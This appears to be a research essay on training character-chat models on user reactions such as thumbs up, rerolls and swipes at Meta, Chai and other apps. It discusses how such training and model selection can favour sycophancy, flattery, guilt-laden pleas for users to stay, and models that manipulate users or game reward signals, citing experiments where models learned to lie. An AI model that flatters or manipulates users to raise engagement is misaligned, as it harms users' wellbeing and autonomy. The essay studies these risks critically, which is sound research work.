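When the team compared versions 7 to 12, the classifiers for continuing and thumbs up largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. A signal can be good enough for comparing models and still be unsafe to train on, because training pushes the model towards responses that the signal wrongly scores highly. Nie and colleagues identified four biases that made users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward.

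Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up models favoured long replies over clarifying questions, although a question may be the reason the final answer is right. People often react only once they have what they came for. A user who asks a character to draw a lighthouse might not rate its question about whether the scene is by day or night, then give the finished picture a thumbs up. A classifier trained on many such chats learns that questions seldom get a thumbs up.

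Users also tend to give a thumbs up as they leave, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model that learns from those reactions will overrate pleasantries and flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Chai's continuation labels had the opposite fault, because they marked the last reply in every conversation as bad. Meta's continuation signal probably shares that fault, since someone who has gone to bed won't answer within ten minutes. Combining it with thumbs up might cancel some of the error, but only if the two were weighted suitably.

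Approval rates also differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. The paper doesn't give the rates, but suppose users gave a thumbs up to 6% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies to image requests. A classifier could then make fairly good predictions by recognising romantic role-play, without learning what makes a romantic reply good.

This shortcut does little harm when all the candidate replies continue the same love scene, because they get similar scores. It is more dangerous when a reply can change the activity. If the traveller asks Maren the lighthouse keeper about the ferry and she flirts instead of answering, the classifier might detect romance and raise the score. Reinforcement learning would then make Maren flirt more often, even with users who only wanted to know about the ferry.

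A related problem affected the annotators' reward model. The team wanted to train on difficult conversations, and first chose those where the model's replies had low average scores. But long conversations scored lower whatever the quality of the replies, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The team switched to conversations where scores varied widely between replies to the same message, which suggested that the model could do well there but often didn't.

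The user's earlier mood also affected the scores. Someone who has enjoyed an hour with Maren may give a thumbs up to an ordinary reply, while someone who is already annoyed may not give one to a good reply. The classifiers learned to rely too much on signs of satisfaction earlier in the chat and too little on the reply itself. Comparing replies to the same message removes much of this bias, but a classifier that mainly detects whether the user is happy is still poor at identifying the best reply.

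### Safeguards and their limits

Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only as extra scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. This limits the damage a biased classifier can do. Suppose a model generates ten replies and the team keeps the one with the highest score. A kind of reply that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts can then be kept at most about once in 100, however much the classifier overrates it. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. Over many steps it can make a rare habit constant, although the penalty for drifting from the reference model slows this down.

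The limit applies to one round of selection. Meta rebuilt its set of selected replies for each version, partly from conversations with the latest model, so a small bias could still build up over several versions.

After version 12, the team also capped the win rate, aiming for about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a sign of overfitting. According to the paper's text, versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but its table lists a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also did well, with a win rate of 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11, but one failed version is little evidence for choosing a threshold.

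Other safeguards dealt with style. The team filtered preference pairs by the difference in their length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not score replies higher just for being longer or having more emojis. It also checked whether phrases such as "I feel like..." were more common in preferred replies than in rejected replies, and whether they became more common after each stage of training. When "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown" each appeared in 3% to 4% of replies, the team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training data. Repetitive phrases fell by 60% in live chats.

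An experiment with emojis showed the limits of this approach. During reinforcement learning, the team deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly affect the score. Even so, the average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had picked up its emoji use from earlier messages in the conversations, because language models tend to imitate the style of the text they continue. They began cleaning those conversations before training as well. Imitation explains why the model used emojis, but it is less clear why its emoji use more than doubled during training, since the earlier messages stayed fixed.

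The reward model may instead have given high scores to something that tends to accompany emojis, such as an excited tone. Training would then have made the replies more excited, and more emojis would have followed. If so, a developer might delete every compliment before scoring and still end up with a more flattering character, because the scores favoured the fawning tone around the compliments. Nie and colleagues don't report a test that would separate the two explanations.

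### More cheerful characters, and users Meta didn't ask

The characters did become more positive. Nie and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it rated 47.3% of version 1's replies as positive in tone and 63.0% of version 8's. The results table has no figures for later versions. Annotators' preferences are a more likely cause than the public's reactions, which can't explain most of the rise because the share had already reached 55.6% in version 7, a week before the launch.

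Nie and colleagues interpret the change as replies becoming more uplifting and supportive, but flattery would also count as positive, as would a cheerful line from a character who is meant to be grim. Some evidence suggests that the characters weren't all simply becoming cheerful. In chats where testers mildly challenged the character to see whether it would stay in role, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8.

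The sentiment score describes only the replies. Nie and colleagues report nothing on users' wellbeing, whether they became dependent on a character, or whether they regretted the time they spent. Meta's engagement measures don't capture these outcomes either. In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A change that made characters more romantic could therefore increase depth without benefiting users.

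Some effects may also take longer than a week to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found no significant direct link between heavier use at the start and later wellbeing. But heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that using companions lowered wellbeing. A seven-day test would be too short to detect this pattern, even if Meta had asked users how they felt. *Position* (2026) argues that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, partly because these are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

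A team can train on behaviour and still set limits based on users' welfare. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), the researchers trained a model on a combination of user behaviours, chosen so that retention alone would not earn a reward. They would have stopped their live experiment if distress or complaints had risen. Nie and colleagues describe safety checks on prompts, replies and new models, but no rule for stopping a test if users were worse off.

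They also don't give users' ages. Meta halted teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*), ten months after it released version 15, so teenagers may have supplied some of the reactions and conversations Meta used for training.

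## How do user ratings decide which model is deployed?

A company can use ratings and rerolls to choose which model to deploy, even if it never trains a model on them. It can try several models on its users, keep the one whose replies they rate highest or reroll least, and drop the others. Meta did this with A/B tests of one new version at a time, and Chai built a system that compares dozens of models a day.

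### Chaiverse

In April 2023 Chai opened Chaiverse, a platform where outside developers can submit language models to its app. By January 2024 they had submitted 1,211, according to Chai Research's *CHAIVERSE* (2024). Most were small models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, that the developers had fine-tuned on data they chose. Chai offered a $1 million prize, but its founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space that paying developers didn't make them submit more often, though it did let them afford more computing. One 17-year-old spent $1,000 from Chai on a computer to train more models.

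The developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Chai runs it on its own servers. According to Chai Research's *Chaiverse*, the page for its developer software, the ratings come from people who enter an "arena mode" in the app, where they see two replies from different models and pick the better one. Developers can download this feedback and see their place on a public leaderboard. Beauchamp said Chai disregards the bottom 80% of models and looks more closely at the rest.

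Unlike swipes, arena votes often compare two good replies, because the voter sees both before choosing. But arena voters have volunteered to judge models, and their tastes may differ from those of people who only want to continue a story.

### From votes to a ranking

Chai ranks the models with Elo scores, a system that chess players use. In its usual form, the predicted chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends on the gap between their scores, R_A and R_B:

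P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Beauchamp said that a developer's first model typically scores about 1,000 or 1,100. A model rated 1,000 should win 36% of the votes against one rated 1,100. Each vote transfers points from the loser to the winner, and an unexpected win transfers more points than an expected one.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the scores on a different scale. Arena, the public chatbot-comparison site whose method Chai copied, fits the model to all its votes at once. If it updated the scores after each vote instead, the order of the votes could slightly change the scores.

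When two evenly matched models are compared over 5,000 votes, the standard error of each model's vote share is 0.7 percentage points, or about 5 Elo points. A gap of 5 points could therefore easily be luck, but a gap of 100 is almost certainly real.

### Three hours instead of 30 days

Beauchamp said that Chai might test three models a week, or five a month, when it relied on 30-day retention tests. With three-hour ratings, it was evaluating 20 to 50 a day by January 2025, and its own team, with about five AI researchers, was producing at least 100 a week. Chai Research now says on its site that it has served 51,000 different language models.

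Needing fewer users matters as much as saving time. To test 100 models for retention with 10,000 new users each, Chai would need a million new users, many of whom would spend their first month with a poor model. Comparing the same models by user votes takes only 500,000 votes.

A vote on one reply doesn't measure retention. A model may write excellent single replies but repeat itself over a hundred of them, which an arena voter would not notice. Chai's 2023 experiment is a reason for caution, because the reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Beauchamp didn't say how closely Elo scores predict retention.

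The best evidence that user ratings decide which model is deployed comes from Chai's 2024 white paper. When Chai combined the top models from its competition, engagement at day 30, measured by screen time, was 40% higher than with its in-house models. The in-house models had already beaten OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by 20%, which gives the 68% total improvement that Chai advertised (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). But Chai combined the winners as well as selecting them, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection alone.

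At Meta, Li and Nath (2026) scored models with a classifier that predicts engagement, then compared those scores with 489 results from 27 live experiments on a deployed assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, they concluded that the scores were good enough to decide which candidates should get a live test first, but they still treat the live test as the standard for the final decision.

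### Different models for different turns

Chai often deploys several of the best models together. In model blending, the app picks a model at random to write each reply. For example, a witty model might write Maren the lighthouse keeper's greeting to the traveller, and a more literary model might write the description of the storm. Each model reads the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, and tends to continue in a similar style.

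In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a blend of three models, each with 6 to 13 billion parameters, on Chai's users for 30 days. They report that the blend had higher retention and engagement than any of its components or GPT-3.5, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters. Because only one model writes each reply, the blend needed about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's compute.

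Comparing the blend with its components is fairer than comparing it with GPT-3.5. The three small models used best-of-N sampling, but Lu and colleagues do not describe using it for GPT-3.5, so some of the blend's lead over GPT-3.5 may have come from the reward model.

The size of the gain is hard to establish. Lu and colleagues show the percentages only in graphs, and summarise retention with a formula for the ratio q between a model's retention on day k and that of Pygmalion, one of the three components:

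log q(k) = Δζ + Δβ log k

Here Δζ describes the model's lead on the first day and Δβ how the lead changes. The blend's values are 0.2 and 0.5. Taken literally, they mean that the blend would have kept about seven times as many users as Pygmalion on day 30 (or nearly nine times, if the logarithms are to base 10). The published values are probably on some other scale, because such a large lead is implausible and Chai claims an improvement of only 30% on its news page.

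These values also conflict with the paper's text. Vicuna, another component of the blend, has values of −0.4 and 0.9, so it starts behind the blend but catches up when log k = 1.5. That is day 5 with a natural logarithm or day 32 with base 10, but Lu and colleagues estimate about a year. They also give the size of each test group as 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another. The claim that blending helped is more credible than any particular figure, partly because Chai has kept using blends. Its production blend in December 2025 included models with 235 billion parameters.

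An app could also use rerolls to choose which model answers next. Lu and colleagues proposed training a classifier on signals such as regeneration to pick the best model for each point in a conversation. Chai's white paper sketched one way to do this, by scoring each model on qualities such as creativity and each conversation on how much it calls for them. Rerolls suit this task because the app knows which model wrote the rejected reply. A user's return the next day is harder to attribute to one model, because the user may have talked to all of them. But Beauchamp said a year later that choosing a model for each request was expensive and did little better than picking at random.

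### Selection in other apps

Latitude changed the default model in its role-play app AI Dungeon, where a language model narrates an adventure, partly because of users' choices. Latitude's *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* (2023) reports that players in preference tests chose replies from MythoMax 50% more often than those from Griffin, the model it replaced. If each test offered one reply from each model, MythoMax won 60% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points. Latitude also cited a survey and the number of players who had already switched to MythoMax.

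The votes come from AI Dungeon players who turn on a setting that occasionally asks them to choose the best of several replies, as described in Latitude's *What is “Improve the AI”?* (2024). AI Dungeon also blends models by switching between them at random to reduce repetition. According to *AI Models and their Differences*, Latitude chooses the models for this mix using feedback, engagement and retention.

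Character.AI selects models with live experiments, which one of its data scientists calls "the tiebreaker" for deciding which models best serve users. The quote comes from *How Character.ai scales AI entertainment with AI experimentation*, a customer story by Statsig, which sells Character.AI its testing software. The story mentions engagement and safety as measures of success, but not star ratings or rerolls.

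A company that kept the model with the fewest rerolls could choose badly. MiniMax found that Talkie's users regenerate replies mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession, to get the moment right. Suppose users reroll 40% of replies at turning points and 10% of other replies. A model that brings a story to a turning point in 20% of its replies would have a reroll rate of 16%. A duller model that does so in 5% of its replies would have a rate of 11.5%, even if both write equally well.

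### The best of 100 equal models

If 5,000 users each rate one reply from a model and 70% approve, the standard error of the approval rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5,000), or about 0.65 percentage points. This is precise enough for judging a single model.

If developers submit 100 models, and users would approve of exactly 70% of the replies from each, some models will score a little above 70% by chance and others a little below. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 71.6%, which is 1.6 points too high. Among 1,211 equal models, the number in Chai's white paper, the winner's score would be 2.1 points too high.

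Deploying the winner doesn't harm users, because the other models are no better. But the company may think it has made progress. If it repeated the contest ten times and added up the apparent gains, it would count 16 points of improvement while true approval stayed at 70%.

Real models differ in quality, so the winner's rating overstates its advantage less than it would if all models were equally good. If true approval rates varied between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-rated of 100 models would score about 5.3 points above average and actually be about 4.8 points better. If the standard deviation were only half a point, as it might be when developers submit slight variations on the same model, the winner would score 2.1 points above average but actually be only 0.8 points better. Selection by ratings is therefore good at finding large improvements but much worse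 at finding small ones.

The standard error is also larger if the same people rate repeatedly. Beauchamp has said both that each model goes to 5,000 users and that ranking a model takes about 5,000 replies. If 500 people each gave ten ratings, and ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 0.65 to 0.9 points.

The remedy is to estimate the winning model's quality only from new ratings, collected after it wins. If a test takes three hours, this adds little delay.

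### Selection for a trait that nobody chose

Over time, a trait that raises ratings pushes the app in one direction, while luck doesn't because it is as likely to raise the ratings of one kind of model as another. Beauchamp noticed in Chai's early days that users loved getting compliments from the AI. Suppose that the average model includes a compliment in 10% of its replies, that this share has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across models, and that each extra point raises approval by a quarter of a point. Suppose also that other differences in quality are unrelated to compliments and have a standard deviation of 2 points in approval.

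Compliments then account for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings. Even so, if Chai keeps the top 20% of models, those models will pay compliments in about 12.4% of their replies. If developers build new models from these, and the new models vary as much as the old ones, the figure rises by 2.4 percentage points in each round. After ten rounds it reaches 34%, though no developer tried to make a model more complimentary and Chai never trained one on votes.

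Chaiverse directs developers to past winners' models as material for fine-tuning, so traits can pass from one round to the next. Beauchamp described developers trying one theory after another and keeping whatever raised their score. Traits that users don't care about can spread too. If romance novels taught a model both to give compliments, which users liked, and to describe everyone's eyes, which they didn't care about, both habits would become more common.

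*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post about general chatbots, warns that live tests could also favor models that keep users coming back. Its author doubted that such tests had yet had a major effect on how models behave. That doubt applies less to Chai, which relies mainly on ratings to judge which models are better.

A company can adjust the ranking for traits it knows about. Arena adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much style affects votes and how each model would rank without that effect. Chai could do the same for compliments if it thought to count them, but it would also have to decide whether to adjust for them. If users regard compliments as part of what makes Maren good company, removing their effect would make the ranking less accurate.

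## Do users choose the more immersive or emotional reply?

A user who keeps a compliment from Maren the lighthouse keeper may simply be enjoying the story, or may be growing attached to her in a way they will later regret. The app logs the same choice in both cases. The argument that such choices favour emotional replies has four steps:

1. The user judges from inside the story. Someone playing the traveller is thinking about the storm and the last ferry, not about how they want to spend their evenings.
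2. They compare the replies by how each one feels at that moment.
3. Any cost, such as lost sleep or less patience with friends, comes later. A single reply causes little of it, so it hardly enters the comparison.
4. Replies that deepen the user's absorption or attachment therefore win more often.

Suppose a plain goodnight from Maren is worth 1.0 to the user on the Bradley-Terry scale. A reply in which she begs the traveller to stay feels worth 1.4, but the sleep the user loses lowers its value by 0.8, to 0.6. A user who goes by feeling alone will choose the plea 60% of the time, but would choose it only 40% of the time if they counted the lost sleep.

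Any of the steps could fail. Some users do think about bedtime while they swipe, a plea may be tiresome rather than moving, and two replies from the same model may be equally emotional.

### Immersion and harmful pull

Immersion is the user's absorption in the character and the story. Suppose the traveller climbs to the lamp room during a storm. In one reply, Maren says it is windy and asks what the traveller wants to do. In the other, she wedges the door with her boot and shouts, "Hold the frame, not the rail. The rail's older than I am." Most role-players would probably keep the second reply, and it would give them the immersion they wanted.

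Emotional pull is a reply's ability to make users feel attachment, longing or reluctance to leave. Users welcome much of it, since a good love story needs longing. It becomes harmful when it works against what they would want after thinking it over away from the chat.

For example, a user types that they have work at seven and must go to bed. In one reply, Maren turns down the lamp and says, "Off you go. The light will be here tomorrow." In the other, she catches the traveller's sleeve and says, "Everyone who tells me that stays gone. Ten more minutes?" The second reply is better drama and the user might well choose it, but it keeps them up when they wanted to sleep.

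A reader can't always tell from the text whether a reply's pull on the user is harmful. The character's hand on the traveller's sleeve does no harm if it is Saturday afternoon and the traveller's departure is only part of the plot. Some creators also ask for possessive characters. Kieserman and colleagues found an unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession, in 18% of the descriptions of 1,468 popular characters and in 9% of a random sample of 1,000. When a character like that pleads with the traveller to stay, the model is following its instructions.

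Immersion can also cause problems for users who aren't attached to a particular character. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* distinguishes people who neglect their responsibilities for an elaborate fictional world from people who treat a chatbot as a real companion. Heavy users also disagree about whether Character.AI is bad for them. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study spent almost seven hours a day on the app and felt lonelier as a result, while another said it had drawn them away from more harmful addictions. To identify when a chat is drawing someone in harmfully, researchers need to know what the user wanted as well as what the character wrote.

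### Choosing between flattering and neutral AI

Most of the relevant experiments used chatbots that gave personal advice. In the experiment most similar to swiping, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of the same model. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The versions had no labels, and each person used them in random order.

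When the researchers asked people which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

As with swiping, each person compared alternatives for the same situation and picked one to continue with. But 45% picked a version that didn't affirm them. The neutral version also went through a second step that removed validating language, which may have made its replies a little stilted.

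In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattery and warmth separately. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that endorsed or criticised their actions, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised people's ratings of the reply and their willingness to return. Warmth alone had no significant effect on either.

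Across three experiments with 2,405 people, participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher than critical ones and were about 13% more willing to come back. People who got endorsing replies were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the two experiments with imagined disputes and by 10% in a live chat about a real conflict from their own lives.

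These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so the results may partly show that people dislike criticism. Each participant also rated only one kind of reply instead of choosing between two. The results suggest that users might keep a reply in which Maren takes the traveller's side, but they give little reason to think that users would choose a reply for its tender tone alone.

Younger users may respond differently. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot told the student, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar guidance but pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings. The adolescents, aged 11 to 15, more often preferred the first chatbot and rated it 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness, against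 2.83 for the second.

Those who preferred it also tended to have more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends. If the same is true of character chat apps, the users who most often choose emotional replies may be among those most at risk from them. However, the second chatbot's reminders would spoil almost any role-play, so people may have preferred the first partly because it had no disclaimers.

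### After the first conversation

A choice between two replies measures their immediate appeal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines later effects through a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

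In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Compared with the reserved versions, the relationship-seeking ones made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month. They also raised people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI.

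The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a group who had only one conversation suggested that the political discussions had helped a little and the personal ones had made no difference. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the four-week and one-conversation groups.

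In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who talked to an affirming AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no worse. They were almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

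Some evidence also suggests that AI companions are not unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Because researchers told people to use the companion, the result may not apply to those who seek one out.

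Kirk and colleagues warn that developers who train on preferences from single conversations will overestimate how much people will keep liking a relationship-seeking AI. Swipe data may have less of this problem, because app users keep making choices for months. If they tire of tender replies, they should choose them less often over time. A developer could check this by comparing the choices the same people made in their first and tenth weeks.

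Return visits could mislead a developer more than swipes. A user who is attached to Maren but no longer enjoys the chats may still open the app every night, yet swipe past another declaration of love.

Kirk and colleagues also found that ratings peaked when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking and fell when it was more so. Users with these preferences would choose an affectionate Maren over one who constantly declares her love. But the moderate version also produced the strongest attachment, so users' dislike of too much warmth wouldn't protect them from becoming attached.

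### The replies that role-players reject

Role-players often complain about the clingy, repetitive characters that one might expect from this argument. In 2024, 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* reported that Character.AI users were tired of characters who repeatedly asked "can I ask you a question" and never got to the point. One user complained that Juri Han, a Street Fighter character, would no longer fight with them. Another missed the weeks when characters moved the plot forward with twists she hadn't foreseen.

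Sudden romance can be just as unwelcome. Some users in Kieserman and colleagues' study found unprompted sexual behaviour annoying, and one said it took them out of the story. A young user in Blake and colleagues' study had developed a plot as long as three books. If that user were planning a shipwreck, they might discard a reply in which Maren confessed her love, however touching it was.

Too much empathy can also put people off in settings other than role-play. In a small pilot study of exercise coaching, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that people considered a chatbot without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying than one that expressed empathy in every message. The empathetic chatbot's replies were also longer, which may partly explain the result.

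This evidence counts against the idea that users reliably choose the most affectionate reply. It is consistent with users choosing the most immersive one, because a fight scene with Juri Han can be more absorbing than an affectionate scene. Most of the complaints are about replies that interrupted a story or made it dull, though users who enjoy clingy characters have less reason to post about them.

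A reply can also be emotionally engaging without being affectionate. If Maren hears footsteps in the empty lamp room just as the traveller is about to leave, the user may stay up to find out who is there. Experiments on warmth and flattery would not measure this effect.

### From advice to fiction

The finding that people prefer affirming advice doesn't imply that they prefer agreeable characters. When a chatbot endorses what somebody did in a real argument, the endorsement is a judgment of that person. In a story, a user may be delighted when a rival sneers at the traveller, because they asked for a rival. The finding applies more directly when users bring their own problems into the chat, for instance by telling Maren about a quarrel with a sister.

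Users might choose warmer replies more often in fiction than they do with assistants. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human-like replies were by calculating whether a language model gave them a higher probability after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Across five preference datasets, people preferred the less human-like replies, which also tended to be less warm. Participants in a user study disliked pleasantries that made answers longer, and found phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" misleading from an AI.

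Neither objection applies strongly to Maren, because feelings are part of her character and a user who wants a story isn't waiting for facts. The preference for less human-like assistants is therefore weak evidence of what users prefer in character chat.

App users have also chosen to talk to a character, whereas researchers usually tell participants which AI to use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that this choice affects how good the support is, but that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Trials may therefore underestimate how much willing users benefit from a character, but still be a reasonable guide to changes in whom they turn to for support.

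### Comparing kept and discarded replies

No published study appears to compare the emotional content of kept and discarded replies in a character chat app. The closest work uses general assistants. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how much the replies in three preference datasets agreed with or validated the user.

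| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. But when Chatbot Arena users made an unjustified moral or personal claim, they preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, users making such claims preferred the less agreeable reply by about 2 points.

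The exception, Chatbot Arena, may be the most relevant result because its voters judge replies to their own messages, as people do when they swipe. But the two replies usually came from different models, and the more agreeable model may also have written better. Rerolled replies often come from the same model, which avoids this problem.

Agreement is also only one part of emotional content. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones, but the preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

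If every reply a model generates is flattering, users cannot choose a less flattering one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three open models had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training began. Many pairs of replies in a character chat app may likewise be too similar in emotional tone to show which tone users prefer.

A company with swipe logs could run the missing comparison in a few steps:

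1. Collect replies to the same message from the same model and character description, where the user saw at least two and kept one.
2. Have people score a sample of the replies for affection, pleas to stay, suspense, vividness and faithfulness to the character, without knowing which the user kept. A language model could score the rest, once its scores agreed well enough with theirs.
3. Calculate how often the more affectionate or more vivid reply won, allowing for length, repetition and sexual content.

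Even a modest preference would be detectable. Suppose half of Maren's replies are affectionate, and users keep 60% of those and 50% of the others. Among pairs with one reply of each kind, the affectionate one would win 60% of the time. With about 4,900 independent pairs, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate as low as 52%. Chai has reported about 14 million retries a day, so finding enough pairs shouldn't be difficult.

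Irvine and colleagues said Chai was releasing conversations from its app. If researchers could match enough discarded replies with their replacements, they could use this data to begin to test whether users choose the more immersive or emotional reply. If not, they could check whether users retried affectionate replies less often, though differences between scenes might explain the result.

The way an app displays replies could also affect which one users choose. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined 474 votes between an AI answer that appeared all at once and one that appeared gradually. The instant answer won only 22% of the votes. An app that prepares some alternatives in the background may display them instantly, so researchers should compare only replies that appeared in the same way.

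Researchers would need users' help to test for harmful pull. Volunteers could tell the app when they meant to stop for the night. If they said goodnight around that time, the app could offer two replies in random order. The replies would be identical except that Maren pleads with the traveller to stay in one and lets them go in the other. The next day, researchers would ask the volunteers which reply they would rather have received, without mentioning which one they had kept. If 60% had kept the plea but only 35% wanted it the next day, many of the users whose swipes favoured the plea would not have wanted it on reflection. The next-day answers would be imperfect too, since someone who slept badly for other reasons might blame Maren.

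## Can training on these choices teach a model to manipulate users?

In experiments, models rewarded for the approval of simulated users have learned to manipulate them by lying and encouraging their worst impulses. Training on real people's reactions has produced milder habits, such as flattery and needless farewells. Nobody has publicly shown that training on swipes or star ratings made a character chat app's model manipulative.

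Manipulation means influencing people through guilt, flattery, deception or similar tactics, in ways they would object to on reflection. A model can manipulate people without intending to. If it sometimes writes a reply in which a character begs the user to stay, and that reply earns a higher reward than a plain goodnight, training will make begging more common.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

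Suppose every plea to stay scores 0.4 points more than a plain goodnight, so users choose the plea 60% of the time. Suppose also that Maren pleads in 5% of her goodnights before training. Ideal training would multiply the odds of a plea by exp(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.5, Maren would plead in 10% of her goodnights. With β at 0.1, she would plead in 74%, more often than users chose the plea.

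Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. A trait becomes more common if replies with it have a higher average exp(r/β) than replies without it, where r is the reward. This amounts to comparing average rewards when β is large, but as β gets smaller, the average depends mostly on the few replies with the highest rewards.

Training can therefore make a trait more common even when users usually dislike it. Suppose nine pleas in ten are tiresome and score 0, the tenth is superb and scores 3, and plain goodnights score 0.5. The average plea scores 0.3, less than a goodnight. With β at 10, training makes pleas slightly rarer. With β at 0.5, it multiplies their odds by 15, and nearly all the pleas the model then makes are superb.

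Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made a model agree with the wrong answer more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

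They also suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people judge replies to their own messages, as everyone who swipes does. They didn't test this.

### How the new model changes the data

Once a company releases the trained model, people's chats with it can supply the next round of training data, as they did at Meta. If Maren now pleads in 74% of her goodnights, about 55% of the pairs of goodnights users compare will contain two pleas. Users' choices within those pairs teach the model which plea works best.

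The mix of users making the choices also changes. Suppose half of an app's 1,000 users choose pleas 80% of the time and the other half choose them 30% of the time, so pleas win 55% of the choices. Over the next month, 10% of the first half and 40% of the second half stop using the app. Pleas then win 60% of the choices, and after another such month 65%. Nobody's taste has changed, but the users who disliked the pleas enough to leave no longer contribute choices.

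This loop can also correct itself. When Maren pleaded in only 5% of her goodnights, fewer than 10% of pairs compared a plea with a plain goodnight. Now that she pleads in 74% of them, 38% of pairs do. If the remaining users have grown tired of pleas, their swipes will provide plenty of evidence of it.

### Single replies and whole conversations

Meta trained its characters on one reply at a time. A developer could instead reward a whole conversation, for example by giving a point for every message the user sends. The credit for the reply at turn t would then include the rewards for all later turns up to the last one, T:

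credit(t) = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

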